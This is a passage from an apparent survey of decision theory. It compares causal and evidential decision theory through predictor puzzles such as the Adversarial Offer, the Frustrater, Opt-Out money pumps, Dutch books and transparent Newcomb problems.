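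On Schwarz's version of CDT, a predictable buyer who loses money is not following the theory's advice, because the theory does not recommend any of his options. He must still either spend his dollar or keep it, and to say that he should keep it, Schwarz has to appeal to an intuition that CDT does not explain.

### Allowing only ratifiable acts

Another repair is to permit only ratifiable acts, meaning those that still look best once the agent is sure of performing them. The Adversarial Offer has none. If the buyer is sure that he will take box 1, buying it has an expected value of −$0.25, while box 2 has at least a 75% chance of holding $3, so buying it has an expected value of at least $1.25. If he is sure that he will take box 2, the same holds with the boxes swapped. If he is sure that he will decline, buying either box has an expected value of at least $1.25, so he would rather buy one.

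If the buyer can randomise in a way the seller cannot predict, choosing each box with equal probability is ratifiable. The seller can prevent this by leaving both boxes empty when she predicts that he will randomise. Once he is sure he will toss a coin, he expects empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar, so again he has no ratifiable option. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a defender could insist that a rational agent can always randomise without anyone predicting that he will, but this amounts to claiming that the case is impossible.

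A rule that strictly required ratifiable acts would forbid everything the buyer can do, including declining. If the rule instead defaults to ordinary CDT when no act is ratifiable, the buyer still buys a box and loses money. Choosing a whole policy in advance by CDT's standard does not help either, because the offer contains only one decision.

### The Frustrater and aversion to risk

CDT compares options by their average results, so one might suspect that the buyer's mistake is to gamble when he could have played safe. Solomon develops this idea for a related case, the *Frustrater*, from *Why Take Both Boxes?* by Spencer and Wells. An agent may take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If he expected her to take a box, he put all $100 in the other one. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

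The causal values of the two boxes always sum to $100, so one is worth at least $50, and CDT never recommends the envelope. However, people who take a box usually get nothing, while people who take the envelope always get $40. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, notes that a difference in opportunities does not explain this as easily as it does in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor expects someone to take a box, that person chooses among $0, $40 and $100. If he expects them to take the envelope, they choose among $40, $50 and $50, so the options total $140 in both cases.

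Solomon proposes combining CDT with Buchak's risk-weighted theory. Suppose that the agent squares the probability of each improvement on the worst outcome, and that her credence is 50% that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and 25% for each box. Either box then gives her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of another $50. She values each box at 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25, so she takes the envelope. If she also revises her credences as she deliberates, and the predictor is right 90% of the time, her confidence that she will take the envelope settles at about 85%.

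Solomon does not claim that such caution is rational. A causal decision theorist who thinks it is can adopt the risk-averse theory, while one who disagrees can say that the envelope appeals to people only because they are irrationally cautious. Solomon also admits that caution makes no difference in *Dicing with Death*, where the worst outcome and its probability are the same with or without the coin.

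The dismissive reply is weaker against the Adversarial Offer, where buyers lose money on average, so the objection does not rest on a preference for safe options. Risk aversion also does not always protect buyers. A risk-averse buyer might weight the $3 by the square of its probability. If he thinks a box is 50% likely to hold the money, he values it at −$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25 and declines. But if he is 70% confident that box 2 holds the money, as in the earlier example, he values it at −$1 + 0.7² × $3 = $0.47 and buys it.

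A more accurate seller can exploit him even when his credences are even. If she is right 90% of the time and offers a prize of $5, he values a box at −$1 + 0.5² × $5 = $0.25 net of its price. But the box he buys contains the prize only 10% of the time, so it is worth 0.1 × $5 = $0.50 on average, half of what he pays. A more cautious buyer requires a more accurate seller, but an infallible seller never pays out and can offer any prize, so only a buyer who considers nothing but the worst outcome is safe from her. Other risk-averse buyers can still be exploited, but at different credences or with larger prizes and more accurate sellers.

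### Imprecise credences

CDT's calculation also assumes that the buyer has an exact credence about what the seller predicted. Borchert argues that the buyer often shouldn't have one. Suppose a box contains coloured balls, and you know only that three are blue and that one of those three has red spots. If you draw a ball, your credence that it is spotted *given that it is blue* should be 1/3, but you have no basis for an exact credence that it is spotted. Similarly, you can learn from a predictor's record how likely she is to be right about each choice and still have no basis for an exact credence about what she predicted this time. Borchert thinks this is true of both the *Frustrater* and the Adversarial Offer.

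An agent without exact credences cannot calculate causal expected utilities, so CDT recommends neither buying a box nor declining. One might object that declining must be irrational, because CDT would recommend buying a box *whatever* exact credences the buyer adopted. Borchert answers with a choice among three options whose payoffs depend on which of two states is actual. One option pays $10 in both states, another pays $11 in the first state and nothing in the second, and a third pays nothing in the first and $11 in the second. In each state some option beats the sure $10, but taking the $10 is still sensible unless one is nearly certain which state is actual. Similarly, for any credences the buyer might have, buying one of the boxes looks better than declining, but neither box looks better than declining under all of them.

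He still needs a rule for deciding. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he could judge each option by its lowest expected value across a range of probability functions. If his range includes a 75% probability that the seller predicted box 1 and a 75% probability that she predicted box 2, the lowest expected value of buying either box is −$0.25. Declining is worth $0, so he keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem, the rule still recommends two-boxing, which is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under every probability function.

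The pessimistic rule also explains why the buyer would want a coin. If he evaluates choosing a box by coin toss before he sees the result, it is worth at least $0.50 to him under every probability function in his range. In *Dicing with Death*, the coin gives the man an even chance of survival under every function. If his range is wide, then for each city, some function gives him almost no chance of surviving there, so he will pay the merchant's fee.

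Few theories recommend both two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the *Frustrater*. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* combines the two problems to show how difficult this is. The agent may take either box, take the envelope for free, or pay $20 for it. The envelope holds $40. One predictor divides $200 between the boxes as in the *Frustrater*, putting $100 in each if he expects the agent to end up with the envelope. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if she expects the agent to pay.

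Borchert and Spencer argue that anyone who accepts both earlier verdicts should take the envelope for free. EDT recommends paying for it, since people who pay usually end up with $60. CDT recommends one of the boxes. J. Dmitri Gallow and Spencer had each proposed a new theory, partly to support both verdicts, but Gallow's recommends a box here and Spencer's recommends paying. The pessimistic rule recommends the free envelope if the agent's credences are vague enough, because the free envelope is worth at least $40, while the paid one may be worth only $20 and either box may be worth nothing.

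Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as a substantial modification of CDT, though it keeps causal dominance. Borchert acknowledges that the pessimistic rule can lead people to refuse new information in ways that seem irrational. The rule protects the buyer only while his credences remain vague. Borchert challenges critics to describe a case in which an agent has good evidence for exact and stable credences about the prediction but should still choose the safe option.

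A seller could try to create one by publishing her records. Suppose she predicted box 1 for half of her last 10,000 customers and box 2 for the other half, all of them bought a box, and 75% found it empty. A new customer who sees himself as typical has reason to give each prediction a credence of about 1/2. Each box then looks worth about $0.50 more than its price, even to a pessimist, although the same records show that customers lose $0.25 on average. A defender would have to reply that the customer's knowledge of his own inclinations makes the records a poor guide to what the seller predicted for him.

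## Sure losses over several choices

A buyer who accepts the Adversarial Offer loses money only on average. One time in four, his box holds $3 and he gains $2. He might also dispute the average, because the figure of −$0.25 is calculated by treating his purchase as evidence about what is in the box. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether such an expectation should guide a choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a series of offers that would leave a follower of CDT poorer whatever the seller predicted.

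### What a money pump has to show

The classic money pump works on someone with circular preferences. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay $1 for each improvement. If she starts with C, a trader can sell her B, then A, and then C again, leaving her with what she started with and $3 poorer. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which a critic argues that a person's attitudes are irrational because of the choices they lead to.

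Dutch book arguments apply the same reasoning to credences. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't. She will pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and another $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

A loss like this counts against a decision rule only under certain conditions:

- **The loss is certain.** It happens however the facts that the agent is unsure about turn out.
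- **She could have avoided it.** Some other series of choices open to her would certainly have left her better off.
- **She knows the rules.** This includes any offers still to come, since anyone can lose money through a surprise.
- **The trader has no private information.** A bookmaker who has already seen the result of a race can profit from anyone.

A seller who predicted the buyer's choice herself would seem to violate the last condition, so Oesterheld and Conitzer have an outsider make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside. The seller then knows exactly as much about their contents as the buyer does.

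Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, makes the first two conditions precise. A sequence of options *ensures* an amount if the agent knows that she would get that amount by taking it. She is *exploited* if she takes a sequence that ensures less than another sequence available to her. An agent who takes a sequence that ensures $35 when another would have ensured $40 is therefore exploited, even if she ends up no poorer than she began.

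### Why Newcomb's problem is not a money pump

Suppose the predictor will examine the agent on Tuesday. On Monday, CDT recommends that she pay up to $979,000 to bind herself to one-boxing. On Wednesday, it recommends that she pay up to $1,000 to be released. A trader who sold her both the commitment and the release would seem to have a money pump.

Suppose the trader charges $10,000 for the commitment and $500 for the release. If she expects him to offer the release, the commitment is worthless to her, because the predictor can foresee that she will buy her way out of it. So she declines the commitment, and the trader earns nothing.

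If the release surprises both her and the predictor, she buys both. The opaque box then almost certainly holds the million, so she leaves with $1,001,000 − $10,500 = $990,500. If she had refused to bind herself, she would probably have left with $1,000. Both she and the trader therefore profit. There is a 1% chance that the box is empty and she loses $9,500, so a loss is possible but not sure.

A buyer who looks ahead also avoids the simplest money pump based on the Adversarial Offer. Once he has paid $1 for a box, he values it at only $0.75, so he would return it for a refund of $0.90, and the seller would keep $0.10 for certain. But if he knows about the refund in advance, he can see that buying a box means losing $0.10, so he doesn't buy one.

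### The Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out

Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this problem by adding a choice before the offer. On Sunday the seller predicts what the buyer will do on Tuesday and fills the boxes accordingly. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. Unless he pays, she offers him the boxes on Tuesday at $1 each, as before. She has not tried to predict his choice on Monday, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows all these rules.

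On Monday, a follower of CDT reasons as follows:

1. If he does not pay, he will face the two boxes on Tuesday. At least one of them will look worth $0.50 more than its price, so he will buy a box, though he may not yet know which.
2. On Monday, his purchase on Tuesday is an uncertain fact like any other, and the seller's prediction is right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding $3, so he expects to gain 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.
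3. Paying to cancel the offer costs $0.20. That is better than an expected loss of $0.25, so he pays.

He is now $0.20 poorer whatever the seller predicted. If he had refused both offers, he would have lost nothing.

The amount she can charge depends on how accurate the prediction is. If it is right with probability *r*, he expects to lose $1 − (1 − *r*) × $3 on Tuesday. With 90% accuracy, the expected loss is $0.70, and he will pay up to that amount to avoid it. With a prize of $3, he will pay only if the prediction is right more than two-thirds of the time, but it doesn't have to be perfect for his loss to be certain.

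The fault lies in Tuesday's purchase, even though he loses the money on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any sensible person would pay on Monday if he expected to use CDT on Tuesday. Someone who used EDT on Monday and knew that he would use CDT the next day would also prefer losing $0.20 to losing $0.25 on average. But someone who used CDT on Monday and expected to use EDT on Tuesday would keep his $0.20, because he would know that he was going to decline the boxes. The buyer resembles the drinker who stays at home because of what he would do at the bar, except that the buyer expects to follow his rule rather than break it.

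A causal decision theorist who can show that CDT does not recommend buying a box can therefore avoid Monday's loss as well. Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided on Tuesday, and concludes that the buyer should refuse to pay on Monday if the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end. The buyer will then do better than a follower of EDT. If the seller can foresee it, and rationality neither permits nor forbids any of Tuesday's options, a buyer who for some reason expected to buy a box would be right to pay the $0.20. But Schwarz denies that CDT would have permitted the loss, because it never permitted the purchase.

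Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a version of CDT under which the buyer should follow the plan he would have committed himself to before his first decision. Refusing both offers is certain to leave him $0.20 better off than opting out, so this version never recommends opting out. But its recommendations can depend on whether someone had a trivial earlier choice. Suppose a woman decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday she could still have influenced the scan, so this version recommends taking one box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the scan, and it would recommend taking both.

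### Paying to switch boxes

The Opt-Out case relies on an unstable choice, so Schwarz can deny that CDT recommends the purchase. Gallow (2022), in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes a case in which the damaging choice is stable. An agent may take one of three boxes, whose contents depend on which box a predictor expected her to end up with. A negative amount is one she must pay.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
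|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box she ends up with, there is an 80% chance that the predictor foresaw it and a 10% chance of each wrong prediction. She tells an assistant which box she wants. If she asks for A, he offers to let her switch to B for $60, and C is no longer available.

Suppose she is sure that she will keep A. She is then 80% confident that the predictor expected A, so A is worth nothing on average and B is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $70. Switching is therefore worth $10 after the fee. Suppose instead that she is sure she will switch. She then thinks that the predictor probably expected B, so A is worth −$70 and B is worth nothing, which makes switching worth −$60 after the fee. In both cases switching is $10 better than keeping A, so CDT recommends paying.

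Switching still looks best once the agent is sure she will switch, unlike the purchase in the Adversarial Offer. Gallow uses only the principle that an agent should choose one of two options if it has the higher causal value whichever of the two she is sure she will choose. Causal decision theorists who want agents to revise their credences while deliberating accept this principle, as do several philosophers, including Gallow, who have proposed alternatives to standard CDT.

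She pays $60 and ends up with a box worth nothing on average. If she had asked for B at the start and refused to switch, she would have been exactly $60 better off whatever the predictor expected. Knowing about the offer in advance does not help her, because she will pay to switch to C if she asks for B, and to A if she asks for C.

This is strictly a money pump only if the predictor is infallible, in which case she always loses $60. Here, her new box holds $100 one time in ten, and she then leaves $40 richer. But whatever the box holds, another series of choices ending with the same box would have left her with $60 more.

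An agent who follows CDT would even pay to change the order in which she considers the boxes. When choosing between two boxes, she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If she must first accept or refuse A, and refusing leaves her to choose between B and C, she knows she would then take C. She likes C less than A, so she accepts A. If she must instead accept or refuse B first, she knows that refusing would lead her to take A, which she likes less than B, so she accepts B. She will therefore pay $60 to start with B rather than A. But if she started with A, she could get B without paying the $60, by refusing A and then choosing B.

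### The traveller in the desert

An agent can also waste something without paying anyone. Richter's traveller spends four hours walking back and forth between Damascus and Aleppo, and he can know in advance that following CDT will lead him to do this.

Meacham considers a puzzle about the traveller's credences. If the traveller knows that he will turn back, a few steps towards Aleppo should not make him more confident that he will end up there. But then he has no reason to turn back, so he will go on to Aleppo, and the steps should have made him more confident. Meacham avoids this puzzle by supposing that each step carries some chance of further, involuntary steps in random directions. A step towards Aleppo then makes the traveller slightly more likely to end up there, however well he knows his own habits.

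The traveller wastes time because he acts on credences that change as soon as he acts on them. A causal decision theorist who thinks nobody should act on such credences can deny that the traveller is following CDT correctly. That defence does not apply to Gallow's agent, who has the same reason to switch no matter how confident she is of what she will do.

### Bets before and during a choice

Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, has proposed a more general way to exploit CDT. Before a choice, an agent uses conditional probabilities to bet on what she will do and how it will turn out, as she does for any other bet. During the choice, under CDT, she uses causal probabilities instead. If the two probabilities differ, a trader can offer her one bet beforehand and the opposite bet while she chooses.

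Suppose an infallible predictor has put $100 in whichever of two envelopes a man will *not* take. He must take one of them, and beforehand he thinks that he is equally likely to take either. The trader then makes two offers:

1. Before he chooses, she sells him a ticket for $2. If he takes the left envelope, the ticket pays him $50 if it is empty and costs him $50 if it is full. If he takes the right one, the ticket is void. He is certain that whichever envelope he takes will be empty, so he values the ticket at 0.5 × $50 = $25 and buys it.
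2. While he is choosing, she offers him $1 to take the opposite side of the same bet. CDT now has him use his credence of 50% that the left envelope is full, even when he considers taking it. The gains and losses on this new bet average out to zero, so he accepts the dollar.

The two bets cancel, and he has lost $1 whichever envelope he takes. He would have avoided the loss by refusing both. Foreseeing the second offer does not protect him if the trader will make it whether or not he buys the ticket. He knows that he will accept it, and without the ticket he would then expect to lose $24. It therefore seems to him worth paying $2 for the ticket to protect himself against his own later choice.

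The same method is supposed to work for any act whose causal value differs from its evidential value. The trader designs a ticket whose payoff depends on the difference between the act's causal value and how well things actually turn out. Before the choice, the ticket is worth the gap between the causal and evidential values multiplied by the probability of the act. During the choice, it is worth nothing under CDT. The trader needs only the agent's credences and utilities to set the prices.

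How far the method generalises is disputed. It does not apply to an act the agent is certain she will not perform. If she is sure she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a ticket about one-boxing is worthless to her, and CDT and EDT agree about the value of two-boxing. Demski replies that a decision theory should also advise agents who are unsure what they will do. But one critic argues that the result depends on why they are unsure. If an agent usually carries out her intended act and occasionally slips, the ticket might get its value entirely from the slips. Selling it back as part of the intended act would then cost her nothing, because the ticket is worthless when that act succeeds.

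Another critic objected that the bets can change which act is best. In his example, an agent can go left at no cost or right at a cost of 10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, and the damage would cost another 1,000. Going right therefore has a causal value of −10 and an evidential value of −1,010. But if a trader offers a prize of 12 for going right undamaged, going right may become the best act, in which case it would no longer be a sign of damage. The critic concluded that the method works for cases like *Death in Damascus* but not in general. Demski responded with bets that cost only about a millionth of a unit, which should be too little to affect the choice.

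A general theorem would have to specify which bets are allowed and how they affect the agent's credences. *When is CDT Dutch bookable*, an online discussion, takes up this question. Demski concludes that the causal and evidential values of any act an agent might really perform ought to agree. He does not treat the argument as a reason to adopt EDT.

Another argument against CDT uses a puzzle about memory called *Sleeping Beauty*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. "Thirders" think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/3, and "halfers" think it should be 1/2. Christopher Hitchcock had already constructed a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT, and *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds one against thirders who follow CDT, using a more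 general version of the puzzle. Together, the two Dutch books imply that CDT's followers are exploitable on either view. But a defender of CDT can blame the losses on Beauty's forgetting, and Meacham's conditions for a fair test of self-endorsement would also exclude such memory loss.

### Spencer's argument

Spencer thinks CDT is false but that exploitability alone does not prove it. His argument uses the Guaranteed Principle, which is about when having more options can be worse. A decision *guarantees* an amount if the agent knows that a particular option would give her that amount, and *forces* it if she knows that every option would. According to the principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to one that forces a smaller amount.

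The principle follows from two simpler ideas. A rational agent would rather be forced to take a larger amount than a smaller one, and she never minds extra options if everything else stays the same. The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose badly, because they may have good reason to avoid temptation.

In *Two Rooms*, an agent who enters Room 1 receives $35. If she enters Room 2, she faces the *Frustrater*, in which she may take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. The argument has two premises:

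1. If CDT is true, an agent who knows that she always follows CDT prefers Room 2 to Room 1.
2. An agent who knows that she always follows CDT prefers Room 1 to Room 2.

If both premises are true, CDT is false. The Guaranteed Principle supports the first premise. If CDT is true, an agent who always follows it is rational, and a rational agent prefers a room that guarantees $40 to one where the agent can only get $35.

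The second premise is a matter of calculation. She knows that in Room 2 she would take a box and not the envelope. If the predictor is almost perfect, the box will almost certainly be empty, so Room 2 is worth close to nothing. Spencer also gives a less extreme example. The agent has a credence of 40% that all $100 is in the first box, 40% that it is in the second and 20% that each box contains $50. If the money is all in one box, she has a 20% chance of choosing that box. Room 2 is then worth

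0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26,

which is still less than $35.

A defender could resist the second premise if the agent could choose a whole sequence at once, such as entering Room 2 and taking a particular box. By CDT's standard, at least one such sequence is worth $50 or more. But Spencer agrees with Brian Hedden, James Joyce and John Pollock that nobody has such options. When the agent stands outside the rooms, she can choose only which one to enter.

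The first premise is easier for a causal decision theorist to deny. She can say that a rational agent would take a box in the *Frustrater* and would know beforehand that it was probably empty, which gives the agent a good reason to avoid Room 2. On this view, extra options can harm even a perfectly rational agent. Spencer finds this unacceptable, because a rational agent should never need protection from her own way of choosing. He thinks the mistake is the choice that a follower of CDT would make in Room 2, and that choosing Room 1 is sensible for someone who expects to make that mistake.

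The Opt-Out case has the same structure. A buyer who pays on Monday is certain to lose $0.20, whereas one who doesn't pay can guarantee $0 by declining on Tuesday. The Guaranteed Principle therefore implies that a rational buyer would not pay.

### Whether a person's stages are like separate agents

Gallow accepts that CDT's followers will pay the $60 but denies this shows they are irrational. An agent who cannot bind herself has to leave later choices to her later self, much as if they belonged to someone else. A group of people can ruin a shared pasture even though each acts rationally, and Gallow thinks the stages of one person's life can produce a similar "tragedy of the commons".

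Spencer gives a case that fits this defence well. *Ahmed's Insurance* is a variation on a problem of Arif Ahmed's. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if he expected her to take both. Before she looks inside, she must bet on the prediction. She can stake $75 to win $25 if it was right, or stake $25 to win $75 if it was wrong. Her total winnings are as follows:

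| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet that he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, then bet that he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet that he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, then bet that he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the agent starts with 50% credence in each prediction. She will later bet that he was right, whatever she takes. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25, while taking both loses $15 for certain. Under CDT, she takes both and then bets that he was right, even though she could have made $25 for certain by taking one box and betting that he was wrong.

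The agent knows the rules and could avoid this sure loss, but Spencer thinks both of her choices are rational. Her earlier self does better by taking both boxes, whichever bet her later self makes. Her later self has seen what she took, so she is 90% confident that the predictor foresaw it, and she does better by betting that he was right. The two selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They both want the most money for the same person, but they disagree because the later one has evidence that the earlier one lacked.

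Ahmed instead uses such cases to challenge causal decision theorists' objection that one-boxers make a choice they know will leave them worse off than some identifiable alternative. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains that Ahmed extends the principle behind this objection to sequences of choices and shows that CDT violates the extended version. He concludes that the original principle is "completely unmotivated". A defender of CDT can answer that an agent controls her present choice but not the whole sequence, so only the original principle should guide her.

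Spencer argues that the analogy with separate agents cannot explain *Two Rooms*. Suppose both selves think the two boxes are equally likely to contain the $100. By CDT's standard, they both value taking a box in Room 2 at $50, taking the envelope there at $40, and entering Room 1 at $35. They agree that every option in Room 2 is better than entering Room 1, yet the agent enters Room 1.

The same is true of the Opt-Out case. If the buyer thinks on both days that the seller was equally likely to have predicted either box, his two selves agree that buying a box is worth $0.50, declining is worth nothing and opting out is worth −$0.20, yet he still pays to opt out.

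Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow CDT. She pays the $0.20 because she knows what her husband will do with their money on Tuesday. Nobody would criticise her for paying, but they might well criticise him for Tuesday's purchase. Treating Monday's buyer as a separate person from Tuesday's likewise excuses Monday's payment, but not the purchase it is meant to prevent.

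Schwarz doubts that the analogy explains even Gallow's case. A tragedy of the commons needs people with conflicting aims, but Gallow's agent always wants to end up with the most money overall. She can also see a reason to switch before she has chosen a box. Suppose the predictor is infallible. If he expected her to switch, her first box holds a bill charging her $100 and the next holds nothing. If he expected her to keep her first box, it holds nothing and the next holds $100. In both cases, switching leaves her $100 better off before the $60 fee.

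### Whether the cases favour followers of EDT

Schwarz compares Gallow's case to Newcomb's problem instead. Over many plays, the box that followers of CDT choose first would usually contain a $100 bill, while the box that followers of EDT choose first would usually be empty, because the predictor knows who will switch and fills the boxes accordingly. So followers of CDT do worse partly because the set-up is less favourable to them, even though, strictly speaking, their options at the start are no worse.

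Gallow thinks this defence is unavailable here. Someone indifferent between the boxes in any pair would not pay to switch, and she would do $60 better on average in the same environment. Schwarz's explanation shows why the two groups find different amounts in their first boxes, but it does not remove the other comparison, in which the boxes stay as they are and the agent asks for the box she will end up with. Schwarz grants that paying $60 seems odd, since nothing about the first box makes it a worse choice than the others.

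Schwarz also accepts that CDT can approve a plan in advance and reject part of it later. He describes a version of Newcomb's problem followed by a bet, in which an attractive form of CDT lets an agent choose a plan that she cannot rationally carry out. In Gallow's case, he thinks the agent could acceptably plan to take a box and keep it, but he does not think she should keep it once she has it. This does not worry him, because no choice of a first box was rational for someone who expected to switch.

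Appealing to favourable conditions helps CDT less in the Opt-Out case. A seller who expects a follower of EDT to decline will put $3 in both boxes, so the follower of EDT does face better boxes than a follower of CDT. But he takes neither box. He saves $0.20 by refusing both offers, and refusing both is worth exactly the same to the follower of CDT.

### How much a sure loss proves

Some philosophers doubt that Dutch books prove much about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument about credences to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey and reports a long debate over whether anyone can make it convincing. Alan Hájek has examined such arguments in general, and Wlodek Rabinowicz those that involve bets at different times.

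Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, suggests that Dutch book arguments work only when they reveal something like a logical contradiction. On her account, an agent is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims involved. This vindicates the argument that credences should obey the laws of probability, but not a similar argument for Reflection, a principle about how present credences should relate to future ones. A causal decision theorist might use this account to deny that the Opt-Out case reveals any incoherence. The buyer's credences obey the laws of probability on both days, and he loses money only because of how his decision rule uses them.

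Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments. CDT is a version of expected utility theory, so it would be odd to accept the theory because of such arguments and then ignore them when they count against CDT. They acknowledge that this reply does not work against someone who accepts expected utility theory for other reasons.

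A defender can also say that we should expect CDT's recommendations to change over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's recommendation changes once the predictor has examined the agent, because she can no longer influence what is in the box. Most decision theorists do not think this change refutes CDT, since the predictor's examination explains it. EDT's recommendation also changes when an agent sees inside transparent boxes.

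Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in the Opt-Out case. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer cannot influence what is in the boxes on either day, and he learns nothing new about them overnight. On Monday he thinks any box he buys will probably be empty, and on Tuesday he ignores this when deciding what to buy. The only difference on Tuesday is that he is now making the choice.

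Causal decision theorists can argue that this difference matters because a person forecasts her future acts but decides on her present one. But the buyer's forecast on Monday was accurate, and he had no new reason to set it aside on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that philosophers need to do more work on what sequences of choices can show. They add that anyone who refuses to judge decision theories by such sequences must still defend CDT's advice in the original Adversarial Offer, where the buyer makes only one choice.

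## Whether evidential decision theory faces the same charges

Someone who gives up CDT because of these cases might turn to EDT, which recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and declining the Adversarial Offer. But EDT also fails to endorse itself in some cases, and philosophers have devised bets on which its followers lose money.

### Transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the first box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone, and the second box holds $1,000. To keep the story consistent, Meacham excludes anyone whose habits would falsify every prediction, such as a person who takes both boxes if the first contains the million and only the first box if it is empty.

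Once the agent has looked, her choice is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain. If she sees the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the first is worth $1,000,000. If she sees that the first box is empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking only the first is worth nothing. EDT therefore recommends taking both, as CDT does. The predictor usually foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find the first box empty.

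Before the agent looks, EDT values taking only the first box, whatever she sees, at $979,000 more than taking both if the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in the original problem. EDT therefore ranks another rule above itself, even for an agent who meets Meacham's conditions for a fair test. She would pay up to that difference to bind herself to one-boxing, if the predictor foresees commitments as reliably as choices. EDT recommends such a commitment until she looks, because committing herself is still evidence that the million is there, whereas CDT recommends it only until the predictor fills the boxes.

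A follower of EDT would also pay not to look. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells considers a version in which the agent can look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxing without looking is worth $900,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes, which is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. A follower of CDT looks, since she will take both boxes anyway.

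An evidential decision theorist can reply that people often change their minds when they learn something, but this agent knows in advance that she will prefer two boxes *whatever* she learns. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that new evidence alone should not change a rational person's preferences in a way she can foresee. If a friend with your values and initial beliefs has learned more than you have and can only advise you what to do, you should follow the advice. Arntzenius thinks you should trust your better-informed future self for the same reason.

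EDT violates this principle because it uses credences conditional on each act, and the average of the conditional credences she might have after looking can differ from the one she has now. CDT uses her unconditional credences about what is in the boxes, and the average of those she might have after looking equals her current credence. For example, if she is 30% confident she will see the million, she is already 30% confident it is there. Arntzenius shows that CDT satisfies the principle for any information about the world before the act, as long as the agent distinguishes the possible states finely enough. But he thinks CDT's unstable choices are a problem, and he finds both theories unsatisfactory.

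### The Yankees and the Red Sox

It is hard to construct a case in which followers of EDT predictably end up poorer than followers of CDT. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis considered a predictor who convincingly announces that he has already rewarded whoever will make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. The announcement makes that choice good evidence of a reward, so EDT recommends it, which contradicts the assumption that the choice is irrational according to EDT.

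Arntzenius instead uses a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games, and a bettor must back one team in each.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Without further information, betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, EDT values the Red Sox bet at $2 and the Yankees bet at $1. If she hears that she will lose, EDT values the Red Sox bet at −$1 and the Yankees bet at −$2. EDT therefore recommends betting on the Red Sox in either case. Over ten games, she expects to lose nine bets and win one, for a net loss of $7.

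A follower of CDT ignores the announcement because her bet does not affect the game. She backs the Yankees every time and expects to gain 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when it is coherent to believe that an act can affect the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the winnings over the wrong group of bets. As Wells explains, EDT recommends the Red Sox only after the announcement. Among bettors told they will win, Red Sox backers make $2 and Yankees backers make $1. Among those told they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. So EDT never recommends a bet that does worse on average among people with the same information.

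Schwarz answers in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)* that this way of grouping the bets already assumes EDT's standard, because it compares bets, as EDT does, by their expected payoff given the bettor's evidence and her choice. If we instead add up winnings over the whole series, as people often do with Newcomb's problem, the followers of CDT are richer.

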